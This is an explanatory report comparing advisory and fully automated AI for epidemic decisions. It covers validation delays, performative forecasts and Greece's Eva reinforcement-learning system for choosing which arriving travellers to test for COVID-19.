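# Human-in-the-loop versus end-to-end AI in public health emergencies

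## The decisions, the models and the degrees of automation

Health authorities use computer models during epidemics to estimate how many people have the disease, forecast how many will need a hospital bed, and compare measures such as testing and school closures. Usually the model produces a number and an official decides what to do about it. In some systems, software acts on the data without a person approving the action. Health authorities faced a practical choice between these arrangements during COVID-19. In 2020, researchers at UN Global Pulse (a United Nations data laboratory), the Montreal AI institute Mila and the World Health Organization argued that models should stay advisory while knowledge of the disease was still changing. That summer, Greece let an algorithm pick which arriving travellers to test.

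### One decision, from data to action

An airport that expects 5,000 arrivals tomorrow but has laboratory capacity for only 850 tests must choose whom to test. When countries reopened their borders in 2020, Iceland avoided this choice by requiring every arrival to take a test or quarantine for 14 days, while Malta at first swabbed travellers at random, as *A year of Covid-19* recounts. An authority can also test the travellers most likely to carry the virus, but it needs a model to predict who they are.

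*Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes a system used in Greece, and the steps below follow it in outline. The first step is to collect surveillance data, which here are forms stating where travellers are coming from and the test results of earlier arrivals. Because these records are late and incomplete, a model turns them into a nowcast, an estimate of the current state of the epidemic. Here the nowcast estimates prevalence, the share of people infected at a given moment, for each place of origin. A forecast then projects that estimate to the time the passengers land. The recommendation that follows might be to test everyone from one region, a tenth of those from another and a few from everywhere else, so that every place is still monitored. The action is to swab the selected travellers and isolate anyone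 who tests positive. Results return within a day or two and are used in the next nowcast.

If 2 in 1,000 arrivals carry the virus, 10 of the 5,000 are infected, and 850 perfectly accurate tests given at random will find 1.7 of them on average. If the model can pick out 850 passengers with a prevalence of 6 in 1,000, the same number of tests will find about five.

### Where the person stands

Decision support gives estimates, forecasts or recommendations to a person who decides, such as an epidemiologist who reads the prevalence estimates and then draws up the testing list herself. A human is in the loop whenever a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. This includes decision support, as well as software that draws up the list but needs an official to sign it before anything happens. If the list goes straight to the airport while an official watches a dashboard and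 can stop or change the system, the human is on the loop.

An end-to-end system goes from data to action without a person approving individual decisions. It may have a human on the loop or no human at all. The airport system with the watching official is therefore end-to-end, since nobody approves the selection of individual passengers.

A decision can be automated even when staff carry it out. At Greek entry points, according to *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic*, screening personnel read each traveller's QR code, which already contained the decision, and directed the traveller either to the testing area or into the country. European data protection law makes a similar distinction, with special rules for decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) explains these as decisions without meaningful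 human intervention. On that reading, a decision is still automated if the person who signs it lacks the time or authority to refuse.

The literature uses these terms more loosely. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI defined "human in the loop" as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, and added that this is often neither possible nor desirable. *Human Agency and Oversight* repeats the group's wording. Being able to intervene is a weaker requirement than having to approve. The designers of the Greek system called its allocation of tests "entirely algorithmic" in one paper, while *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, another of their papers, presents the whole design as "human-in-the-loop analytics". Both labels are defensible, because software chose which passengers to test while officials set the limits and decided on the rules for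 whole countries.

In machine learning, "end-to-end" also describes a single neural network trained to go from raw input to final output, such as from the pixels of a chest X-ray to a diagnosis, without separate hand-built stages. That sense concerns how engineers build a model and is not the one used here. In this report, such a network is decision support if its diagnosis goes to a doctor, while a chain of simple programs that ends in an automatic quarantine notice is end-to-end.

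### The older scale of levels

Engineers were grading automation long before these terms spread. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it narrows them, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto. From level 7 to level 9 the computer acts first and reports to the person less and less, and at level 10 it acts without involving anyone. In the vocabulary above, level 5 is the last level with a human in the loop.

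A single number for a whole system, however, leaves out the differences between its parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. At the imagined airport, the analysis is almost wholly automatic, the choice of which passengers to swab may or may not be, and the swabbing is manual.

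Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the single line because it implies that more automation always means less human control. He proposes two separate axes and argues that good designs can score high on both. Border testing gives his point some support, because an official who could never review 850 choices in the time available can still set the number of tests, exclude a variable or order extra tests for one region. Shneiderman accepts low human control for devices such as airbags, which must act before anyone could intervene, but asks that they be designed and tested with extreme care.

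### Four emergency decisions

The oversight a decision needs depends on the harm a mistake would cause. Parasuraman and colleagues include the seriousness of an action's consequences among their criteria for choosing a level of automation, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) says that oversight should be proportionate to risk. In an epidemic, it helps to divide risk into scale, frequency, reversibility and how long the result takes to appear.

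| | One border test | One quarantine order | A hospital's bed plan | A national lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually decides | Border health staff, under a health ministry's rule | A public health officer; in England, a magistrate at a local authority's request | Hospital managers, with the regional health authority | The national government; in the United States, mostly state governors |
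| Scale | One traveller | One person or household | Hundreds of patients and staff | Millions of people |
| Frequency | Thousands a day | From a few to thousands a day | Daily or weekly | A few times in a pandemic |
| Reversibility | A needless swab costs little; a missed infection is already in the country | The officer can lift the order, but not return the lost days | Managers can reopen wards within days; postponed operations stay postponed | The government can lift it; lost schooling and income remain |
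| Wait for a result | One or two days | Days to two weeks | Two to four weeks | Weeks for infections, years for the wider costs |

Frequency and speed determine how much anyone can learn from a decision. The airport's 850 tests produce 850 results by the end of the week. A government that locks down twice has two results, and neither shows what would have happened without the lockdown. The government needs a counterfactual estimate for that.

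The border test is a less tidy case than the table suggests. Infected travellers who are not tested never appear in the data. Each choice of whom to test is small, but the rule behind the choices has a larger effect, because a model that underrates the risk from one region repeats the error with every flight from there. Approving that rule is a different task from approving each swab, and it looks much more like the decisions on the right of the table.

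Campbell (2026), in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making*, explains that in a big or highly visible emergency, those larger decisions often pass from specialists to elected officials, who bear the political responsibility and are sometimes the only people with the legal powers to act. In every American state, the governor can declare an emergency and suspend laws that hinder the response. Few governors have any training in epidemiology, so the officials with the most authority over a lockdown may be poorly equipped to judge a model's output without help.

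### Reading an epidemic through late and partial data

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect. With R at 2, 100 infections lead to 200, then 400, then 800. With R at 0.8 they dwindle to 80, 64 and 51. The pace also depends on the generation interval, the time from one person's infection to the infections that person causes. If that interval were g days for everyone, infections would multiply by R every g days, and the doubling time, the time in which infections double while an epidemic grows, would be

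doubling time = g × ln 2 / ln R.

If g is 5 days, the doubling time is five days when R is 2 and about ten when R is 1.4. Real intervals vary from person to person. Researchers also almost never observe the exact times of infection, as *Artificial intelligence for modelling infectious disease epidemics* (Kraemer, Tsui and colleagues, 2025) points out, so R is an estimate.

Reporting delays are dangerous when an epidemic is growing. Bastani and colleagues compared the prevalence among asymptomatic travellers with the case counts their home countries published, and found that the counts most often lagged by nine days. If infections double every five days, they multiply by about 3.5 in nine, so the count an official reads today reflects an epidemic less than a third of its present size.

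A nowcast estimates how many cases have occurred, including those not yet reported. If 60% of a day's cases normally reach the database within three days, then 300 reports after three days imply about 500 cases. If laboratories fall behind and only 40% arrive in that time, the true figure is 750, but the model still gives 500. Kraemer and colleagues similarly warn that an apparent decline in cases may reflect slower reporting or scarcer tests.

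Low prevalence also makes estimates from small samples unreliable. If 100 travellers are tested from a country where 2 in 1,000 have the virus, there is an 82% chance of finding no cases. A single positive case would give a raw estimate of 1%, five times too high. In the Greek data from late August 2020, the typical error of such raw proportions was at least 1.8 percentage points, while typical prevalence was 0.2%, so for individual countries they were less accurate than assuming that nobody was infected.

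### Validation and distribution shift

Validation means checking a model against outcomes it was not built on, in the setting where officials will use it. For example, a model might forecast hospital admissions for each of 20 weeks, giving a range that should contain the actual number 80% of the time. About 16 of the 20 outcomes should fall inside their ranges. If only nine do, the model is overconfident, even if it closely fits the seasons used to build it.

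A model that passes testing can still become inaccurate through distribution shift, a change in the data or in how they relate to outcomes. Campbell describes a hypothetical state health department that forecasts hospital beds two to four weeks ahead and has tested its model on past influenza seasons. Midway through the winter, a more severe strain appears. For example, if 2% of infections used to need a bed and 4% now do, 10,000 infections will fill 400 beds where the model predicts 200. In Campbell's scenario, reviewers catch the discrepancy within 48 hours. This illustrates how review could work, but the scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often review succeeds.

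Google Flu Trends used internet searches to predict influenza outbreaks. It did well at first but later failed, and Google withdrew it. Shneiderman attributes the failure to programmers who did not anticipate changes in search algorithms, user behaviour and society.

### Types of model

Mechanistic models represent the process of infection. The simplest common one divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered. Each day brings βSI/N new infections and γI recoveries, where β measures how readily the infection passes between people and γ is the daily rate of recovery. In a wholly susceptible population, R equals β/γ, so β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 give an R of 2. Once half the population is immune, R falls to 1. A modeller can lower β to represent a school closure that nobody has yet tried, but the result will be only as accurate as the guess about how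 far β falls.

Machine-learning models instead learn statistical relationships between past data and later outcomes. Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues (2024) find in *Machine learning for data-centric epidemic forecasting* that these models can use data such as search queries and movement data more easily than mechanistic models can, though deep neural networks are harder to explain. A new disease provides little past data to learn from. Kraemer and colleagues see a partial remedy in large networks already trained on time series from many fields, which can forecast an unfamiliar series without retraining. Hybrid models combine the mechanistic and machine-learning approaches, for example by training a network to follow the equations of disease spread. In reinforcement learning, which the Greek designers used, engineers train a system to choose actions by rewarding it according to the results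 of those actions, so the system outputs a decision directly.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines AI agents as compound software systems that include one or more AI models and take actions in an environment. A language-model agent asked to prepare a bed plan might query the hospitals' databases, run a mechanistic model, write the transfer orders and, if its permissions allow, send them.

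Feng and colleagues argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so even a very capable agent may have to consult its user before every step. The same holds for older models, since a health ministry could let a three-line mechanistic model close schools automatically. Feng and colleagues grade agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the scale, describes the approver as a user the agent consults only in specified risk scenarios. Under that definition, a bed-planning agent might move ten patients by itself but need a signature before moving a hundred, which would make it end-to-end for the first decision and keep a human in the loop for the second.

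## The case for keeping models advisory until they are validated

*Considerations, Good Practices, Risks and Pitfalls in Developing AI Solutions Against COVID-19* (Luccioni, Bullock and colleagues, 2020) argues that, "at this stage", developers should build models to augment human decision making and not to run end to end, because human understanding of the pandemic is changing rapidly and researchers therefore cannot fully validate many of the approaches on offer. The paper is a short review of AI work on COVID-19 by researchers from UN Global Pulse, Mila and the WHO, and it makes this argument in a single sentence at the end.

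The contrast with human decision making suggests that "end-to-end" here means AI handles the whole decision, not what the term means in machine learning. The recommendation is narrower than a ban because it is temporary and rests on doubts about many approaches, not all.

### What the 2020 review found

The review builds on an earlier survey, *Mapping the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Applications against COVID-19* (2020), which covered more than 300 papers and preprints. In some of that work, researchers had used AI to predict the structure of the virus's proteins and to pick out existing drugs worth testing. Few of these projects had reached formal evaluation, partly because making and testing compounds is slow and expensive.

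Many papers on reading medical images in hospitals used small, poorly balanced datasets that mixed several populations, and evaluated their models with flawed procedures. Most had no plan for fitting the model into clinical work. The epidemic forecasts relied on extremely limited data, and countries tested, traced and reported cases differently, so a model built in one country might not work in another.

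These findings support the claim that many models lacked validation, but they only partly support the explanation. A small dataset and a flawed evaluation would leave a model unvalidated for any disease, even a well-understood one. Better research practice can fix those faults but can't stop a new disease from changing. Luccioni and colleagues also found imaging systems that institutions had already approved for hospital use, some for triage and some with a radiologist in the loop.

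### Changes in the question, the treatment and the patients

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2020), in *The Challenges of Deploying Artificial Intelligence Models in a Rapidly Evolving Pandemic*, explain that a model can go out of date within weeks because doctors need different things from it as the epidemic goes on. At the start they need a sensitive way to detect the few existing cases, but there is almost no data to build one with. As cases multiply they need to sort large numbers of patients quickly and predict how long those patients will use ventilators and intensive care beds. Later they want to know which survivors are at risk of lasting damage, such as scarring of the lungs.

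Treatment also changes during an emergency. As doctors learned more about COVID-19, they gave early intubation a lower priority. A model trained on data from the first weeks to predict who will need a ventilator has partly learned what doctors did then, so its predictions can become wrong even if the virus stays the same.

The share of patients who are infected affects how often a model's positive results are correct, even if the model works equally well on infected and uninfected patients. Suppose a model flags 90% of infected patients and clears 90% of uninfected ones. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, 90% of those it flags are infected. When only 2% have it, the figure falls to about 16%. Hu and colleagues point out that validation data from the beginning or peak of an outbreak can contain unrealistic proportions of uninfected people. They also cite a model for reading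 chest X-rays that performed worse on data from elsewhere. The probability that it scored a random sick patient above a random healthy one dropped from 0.93 to 0.82.

Most of the COVID-19 models for diagnosis and prognosis were "locked", meaning their developers had made no provision for updating them. Hu and colleagues recommend validating models before deployment, then monitoring them continuously and adapting them to each hospital, for example by retraining them on a small set of local data. Their recommendations do not include human approval of each decision. Their evidence therefore strengthens the premises of the 2020 argument but points to a different conclusion, because engineers could also monitor and retrain an end-to-end system.

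### How long the outcomes take

Validation has to wait for outcomes, and infections multiply in the meantime. Take a model that predicts on the day of diagnosis which patients will die within 28 days, in an epidemic with a doubling time of five days. Before anyone knows the first outcomes, infections grow by a factor of

2^(28/5) = 2^5.6 ≈ 49.

If infections doubled every ten days, the factor would be 7. If the outcome were a test result that arrives in two days, as at an airport, infections would grow by about a third in that time, even at the faster pace.

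A handful of outcomes is not enough to judge a model. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more, where an event is a patient who has the outcome in question. The recommendation comes from resampling a large dataset to see how sample size affected the measured performance of six published models. If 2% of patients die, a validation with 100 deaths must follow 5,000 patients. A health service that starts with 100 diagnoses a day, doubling every five days, needs about 15 days to enrol them. With 28 days of follow-up, the last outcomes arrive on day 43, when infections would have grown nearly 400-fold if nothing had slowed them.

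Statisticians have since become less comfortable with a fixed number. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites advice to aim for more than 250 events. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat such rules only as a starting point, because the number needed depends on the model and the setting. Their example is a model for predicting which adults in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate. Researchers would need 949 patients, of whom 408 (43%) would be expected to deteriorate, to measure precisely how well the predicted risks match what happens. Samples of 100 patients are much too small. In simulations of that size, between about 60% and 100% of the patients given a 90% risk by a perfectly calibrated model deteriorated.

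While an epidemic is growing, however, waiting for more events adds little delay. Raising the target from 100 deaths to 200 adds only about five days, because the total number of patients roughly doubles in that time. The 28 days of follow-up stay the same however many patients there are. If the epidemic is shrinking and the 100 daily diagnoses halve every ten days, the service will see fewer than 1,500 further patients and about 30 deaths. It can then never reach 100 events with its own patients and would have to borrow data from other places, where the patients and treatments may differ.

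Validation can be slow even when results arrive quickly. The airport described earlier finds 1.7 infected travellers a day with 850 random tests, so it would need 59 days to find 100.

*Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) identifies the combination of a short doubling time and a long delay before interventions take effect as a central difficulty in responding to the epidemic. By the time a government can see that a measure has failed, the epidemic is already larger.

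### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even when the outcomes are known, they may not show whether the model was right. If a forecast of 1,000 hospital admissions frightens people into staying at home and only 500 patients arrive, the forecast may still have been an excellent estimate of what would have happened without the warning, even though it looks badly wrong. *Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) noted that a dire prediction can change behaviour enough to reduce cases.

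Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Developers normally look for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed distribution of data. Here the distribution depends on the model, so the quantity to minimise is the performative risk,

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data Z drawn from D(θ),

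where θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ for its error on a data point, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. Because θ appears twice, a change to the model alters both its predictions and the outcomes against which anyone can check them. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Retraining it on those data leaves it unchanged.

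Suppose 1,000 people would be admitted next week if no forecast were published, and the public avoids one admission for every two forecast. A forecast of F then leads to 1,000 − F/2 admissions, so a forecast of 1,000 produces 500. If forecasters respond by publishing 500 in the same circumstances, people relax and 750 are admitted. A forecast of 750 produces 625, and further corrections approach 667, the only forecast that would prove accurate. But if the public avoided 1.2 admissions for every one forecast, a forecast of 500 would lead to 400 admissions, a forecast of 400 to 520, and a forecast of 520 to 376, with the error growing each time.

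Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges on a stable model if the data do not react too strongly to changes in the model and the error function is suitably curved and smooth. Without these conditions, it can fail to converge. They also assume that using the same model twice produces the same data. This assumption fits epidemics poorly, because immunity builds up and a second warning may not affect people as the first did, so forecasters can't count on retraining to produce a stable model.

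In some cases no single forecast can be right. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give an example in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. Any forecast above one half is wrong because few infections follow, and any other forecast is wrong because many do. This happens because the outcome changes abruptly at one half. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*, economists showed in the 1950s that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, as in the example with 667 admissions, there must be a forecast that comes true.

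Boeken and colleagues' solution is to make a separate forecast for each action, such as many infections without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts can remain correct after they are published. But officials take only one of the two actions, so the other forecast is counterfactual and nobody can check it directly. Past accuracy is a weak substitute for that check. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) warns that a model can forecast well in the short term while relying on wrong assumptions about how the disease spreads, and that using it to predict the effect of a new intervention adds further assumptions about behaviour and surveillance.

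Britain had a prominent case of this confusion. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published Report 9, which showed how far demand for critical care beds could exceed supply. The government immediately changed its strategy and within days introduced almost all the measures the team had recommended. Critics later called the model too pessimistic, because infections and deaths were lower than it had projected for an epidemic without those measures. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) argues in reply that what happened under one policy cannot refute a projection of what would happen under another. The paper suggests, more tentatively, that the controversy contributed to ministers' reluctance to order the short lockdown that their scientific advisers wanted that autumn.

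Modellers have tested their forecasts too little, even where they could. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) cites a review of COVID-19 models that account for changes in behaviour. Researchers fitted their model to observed data in 68% of the studies but compared its forecasts with observed data in only 25%. Testing is most needed when policy changes. According to *SL-BiLEM* (2026), new restrictions break the statistical relationships a model learned beforehand, causing distribution shift just when officials most need an accurate prediction.

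A published forecast can change the behaviour it predicts, which makes the model harder to validate. This effect, called performativity, can occur whether or not an official has to approve any action, so it is not a reason to prefer advisory models to end-to-end ones. An automatic rule may even be easier to evaluate afterwards, because its records can show exactly which data led to each action, whereas an official may have acted on a telephone call that appears in no dataset.

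### The premise about human judgement

When researchers cannot validate a model in time, the case for leaving the decision to a person also assumes that officials who receive the model's advice will decide better, in the same unfamiliar conditions, than the system would by itself. Luccioni and colleagues offer no evidence for this assumption, because they reviewed models and did not compare automatic decisions with human ones.

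Much of the doubt about models applies to people too. An official facing a new virus has experience only with other diseases, sees the same late and incomplete reports, and must wait the same 28 days to find out who died. If the novelty of the virus makes a model's record a poor guide to how it will perform, the official's record is a poor guide for the same reason.

A person may still help. If she hears that a laboratory has stopped reporting, or that doctors no longer intubate early, she can discount a forecast that doesn't account for the change, which a locked model cannot do. There is also a precautionary argument for involving people, even if they are no more accurate on average. Several officials working separately will tend to make different mistakes, whereas one system repeats the same mistake everywhere until somebody notices. This argument is strong for quarantine orders and weak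 for airport swabs, where a needless test does little harm. Experiments are needed to compare people with models, and *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) addresses one part of that comparison.

The 2020 argument also depends on the premise that a system needs validated predictions to act well. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* disputes this with simulations in which a rule adjusts the strength of interventions according to recent case counts. A thermostat similarly corrects the temperature without forecasting the weather. The result applies to a real population only as far as the simulated one resembles it, and the people who set such a rule still need to know roughly how strongly infections respond to restrictions. Still, the result weakens the inference that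 no system should act on a disease because we cannot predict it.

### How long "at this stage" lasts

The words "at this stage" suggest that the restriction should eventually end, but Luccioni and colleagues don't say how to decide when. The obvious test would be whether a model has passed enough validations. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, found no consensus on how many validations are enough.

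Validating a model once is not enough. The developers of the deterioration model in Riley and colleagues' example built it with data from 66,705 patients and validated it on another 8,239 in London, with satisfactory results. Riley and colleagues still say it needs further validation, because vaccines and other interventions have arrived since. The requirement for validation is therefore better applied to a particular model in a particular place and period than to the pandemic as a whole, since a model that meets it in the autumn can fail it by the spring.

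The recommendation had changed little five years later. In a 2025 article in *Nature*, Kraemer and colleagues sketch how AI might help in a hypothetical outbreak across several countries. Engineers train a system in an outbreak simulator to meet objectives that people have defined. The system then uses real surveillance data to recommend control measures, which policymakers validate and correct before acting. The article describes ensemble forecasting, which combines the forecasts of several models, as standard practice for influenza and COVID-19, but rates the maturity of reinforcement learning in public health decision making as "Conceptual, theoretical". That label fits national policy better than border testing, since the article also cites reinforcement learning that had already supported testing decisions at airports.

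Kraemer and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning can predict outbreaks with enough certainty to be practical, a question that better evidence might settle. They also argue that every pandemic policy contains value judgements, such as who should get vaccines first, and that no technical solution can fully quantify the trade-offs. To train a system that chooses between closing schools and keeping them open, somebody has to decide how much lost schooling to accept to prevent one death, and validating the system would not supply that number. People therefore have a lasting role in setting objectives, although this alone does not require them to approve every action that follows.

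*Leveraging AI for infectious disease modelling and public health decision making* (Kraemer, Tornimbene and colleagues, 2026), a report on a WHO forum, still holds that AI should complement human judgement instead of replacing it. It adds that even defining a suitable benchmark is difficult where data are sparse or inconsistent over time.

More capable AI can shorten the delay. According to the 2025 article, AI could cut the running time of epidemic models from weeks to hours. If infections double every five days, they will have grown about 340-fold by the time officials receive a result that took 28 days of follow-up and 14 days of analysis. If the analysis takes an hour, they will have grown about 49-fold. AI could also reduce the amount of new data needed. In *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics*, Lau, Metcalf and colleagues (2026) ask whether a single model, pretrained on many diseases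 and settings, could adapt to a new outbreak with minimal data. Such a model might come with a record of how well it had adapted to earlier outbreaks, which would be useful evidence even though it didn't cover the new virus.

A better model does not shorten the wait for outcomes measured at 28 days. It might identify oxygen levels on the third day as a predictor of death, but with a new disease, doctors would have to wait for the deaths to confirm it. A better model also does not make it possible to observe the epidemic that would have followed a different decision. Faster measurement can help where the delay comes from testing and reporting. In the feedback simulations, cutting the delay in case counts from 14 days to two reduced total cases by 80% and the average level of intervention by 6.7%. The remaining delay limited how well the rule could perform, however carefully its designers tuned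 it.

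## The case for automating narrow, repeated decisions

The feedback rule in those simulations could react only as fast as case counts came in. At a border, thousands of test results come back every day, each within two days of the swab, and a needless test does little harm. The decisions are also so similar that one passenger's result is evidence about the next passenger from the same place. The argument for automation is that software can correct its mistakes every morning here, while a committee would have to wait until its next meeting. The argument for contact-tracing apps, which send alerts without an official approving each one, is similar.

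Luccioni and colleagues' doubt about validation applies less here, because a testing system needs little knowledge of the disease. It only has to estimate which groups of travellers are testing positive more often, not predict who will become seriously ill or how people will respond to a lockdown. Each day's results provide a new check on the estimates.

From 6 August to the end of October 2020, Greece used a system called Eva to choose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19 at all 40 points of entry. The country had opened its borders on 1 July because it could no longer bear the economic loss, as Hamsa Bastani, one of Eva's designers, explains in WBUR's *How Greece used AI to reopen its borders and curb COVID* (2022). The government first planned to test arrivals at random, and it could not quickly add capacity because new laboratory equipment would have taken three to six months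 to arrive and install. Each day in August and September, Eva processed forms from about 41,830 households, and staff tested 16.7% of arriving households, using about 5,400 tests.

### From a traveller's form to an estimate

One member of each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving the country and region they were coming from, their age group and gender, and where and when they would enter Greece. With about 17,000 regions, ten age groups and three gender options, there were more than 500,000 possible kinds of traveller, most of which would never have enough test results to support an estimate.

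Eva therefore began with countries, of which about 170 appeared in a typical fortnight, and split one only if the results justified it. Once a week it ran a LASSO regression, which predicts an outcome from many possible factors by minimising

prediction error + k × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …),

where each w is the weight given to one factor and k sets the size of the penalty. The penalty drives most weights to exactly zero, so a factor keeps a weight only if it improves the predictions enough to justify the cost. If Madrid kept a positive weight after the regression had allowed for the estimate for Spain, Eva replaced "Spain" with "Madrid" and "Spain, not Madrid". Over the whole summer, it separated only a handful of regions and never found age or gender useful. Bastani and colleagues suspect that the form was to blame, because one person's age stood for a family of different ages.

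Eva then estimated the prevalence in each group every day. As the late-August figures showed, the raw share of positive tests was too noisy to use by itself. Eva combined it with the average for similar groups, using a method called empirical Bayes:

estimate = (n × r + S × m) / (n + S).

Here n is the number of tests in the group over the last 14 days of results, r is the share that were positive, m is the average across comparable groups, and S determines how strongly the average counts. The method is called "empirical" because m and S are estimated from the test data. If m is 0.2% and S is 300, a group with one positive in 100 tests gets an estimate of 0.4%, while a group with 50 positives in 5,000 tests gets about 0.95%, although the raw share is 1% in both. The estimate for a small group stays close to the average until the group has more results.

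### Why some tests went to groups that looked safe

Testing only the groups with the highest estimates would soon leave the system with no information about the others. Suppose one country has a prevalence of 0.5% and another 0.2%, and every test goes to the first. If infections in the second country double every five days, its prevalence will pass 1% within 12 days, and Eva will have no recent results to show the change. Bastani and colleagues call this a "blind spot". Chugg and Ho (2021), in *Reconciling Risk Allocation and Prevalence Estimation in Public Health Using Batched Bandits*, studied the same problem after helping to design a door-to-door testing programme. They found that strategies that always favour areas known to be risky often do worse than random testing, because they miss outbreaks in new places.

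Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide her coins between the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) and machines she knows too little about (exploration). Eva handled the trade-off with a risk score called an optimistic Gittins index, which can be written as the solution of

index = (1 − γ) × p + γ × E[max(θ, index)],

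where p is the group's estimated prevalence, θ is its true prevalence, E averages over the plausible values of θ, and γ is the weight given to future benefits. The maximum appears because the system can send later tests elsewhere if a group turns out to be safe, but can keep testing it if it turns out to be dangerous.

For example, suppose a group's prevalence is equally likely to be 0% or 0.4%, so its estimated prevalence is 0.2%. If γ is 0.9, its index is about 0.36%. A second group with a prevalence known to be 0.25% has an index of 0.25%, since there is nothing more to learn about it. The uncertain group gets the next test despite its lower estimate. The index is called "optimistic" because it is calculated as if one more round of testing will reveal the true prevalence.

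Eva had to assign the whole day's tests in advance, without the results from the previous two days. Without a correction, the group with the highest index in the morning would have kept the highest index all day and received test after test. Eva therefore counted the expected result of each test as soon as it assigned the test. For a group with an estimate of 0.2%, it added 0.002 of a positive result and 0.998 of a negative one. This left the estimate unchanged but reduced the uncertainty, so the index fell and the next test could go to another group.

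The correction made a large difference on the data for 1 September. Bastani and colleagues compared allocations with and without it for ten countries, including one with an estimated prevalence of 2.89 per 1,000 and another with 0.54. Without the correction, the algorithm would have selected about 30% of travellers from the first country for testing and more than half of those from the second. With it, the algorithm selected nearly everyone from the first and very few from the second.

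Each port also had its own limit on tests. When a group's turn came, Eva assigned the test to whichever port had the most tests left, so that busy ports would keep some for rarer nationalities. It then chose passengers from the group at random. The port limits caused some odd results. On one typical day, the group with the lowest risk received many tests because its members were landing at a port with unusually large capacity.

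The designers also adjusted Eva so that every group with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests a fortnight, which they considered roughly enough to tell a prevalence of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. This safeguard is modest, since 500 tests of a group at 0.5% still have an 8% chance of finding no positives. After a spike in mid-August, about 40% of Eva's tests went to passengers whom a purely exploitative system would have skipped. Using these tests to monitor other groups immediately lowered the average estimated prevalence among tested passengers by roughly 20%.

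### Estimating what other rules would have found

Greece did not run random testing alongside Eva, so Bastani and colleagues had to estimate what it would have found. They used inverse propensity weighting, which takes the infections found in each group and multiplies them by

(chance of a test under the other rule) / (chance of a test under the rule actually used).

Suppose a system tests half of the riskiest sixth of arrivals and finds 10 cases, and tests 10% of everyone else and finds 2. It tests 16.7% of arrivals overall. Random testing at that rate would test the risky travellers a third as often and find 10 × 16.7/50 ≈ 3.3 cases among them. It would test the others more often and find 2 × 16.7/10 ≈ 3.3 cases. The total is about 6.7 cases, compared with 12 for the targeted system.

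The designers compared Eva with random testing and with three rules that tested travellers in proportion to their home country's published cases per head, deaths per head or share of positive tests. Each figure below is the ratio of infections Eva found to those the other method would have found with the same number of tests.

| Alternative rule | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
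| Published cases | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Published deaths | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Published share of positive tests | 1.25 | 1.14 |

Random testing would have needed 85% more tests to find as many infected travellers as Eva did in the peak months. Eva's designers estimated that random testing would have found 54.1% as many with the same number of tests, with a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points, so anything from about 60% to 120% more tests is within one standard deviation. Eva's advantage shrank in October because there were fewer travellers and staff could test about 31% of them, and it would disappear if staff could test everyone.

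Automation made the choice of whom to test easier to evaluate. Inverse propensity weighting gives a fair estimate only if every group has some chance of a test and selection within a group does not depend on who is likely to be infected. Eva's exploration helped meet the first condition, and its random selection helped meet the second. Border agents chose extra passengers on their own judgement in only 0.6% of arrivals, and the designers left those passengers out of the analysis. If agents had often picked travellers who looked ill, the estimate would have been much less reliable.

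The comparison also gave the published-data rules some advantage, because they used figures that had been cleaned up afterwards, which no government had at the time. In the months before Eva started, 51% of the daily test counts from travellers' home countries were missing or undefined, as were 12% of the daily death counts. In late May, Spain reported a large negative number of deaths to correct an earlier total.

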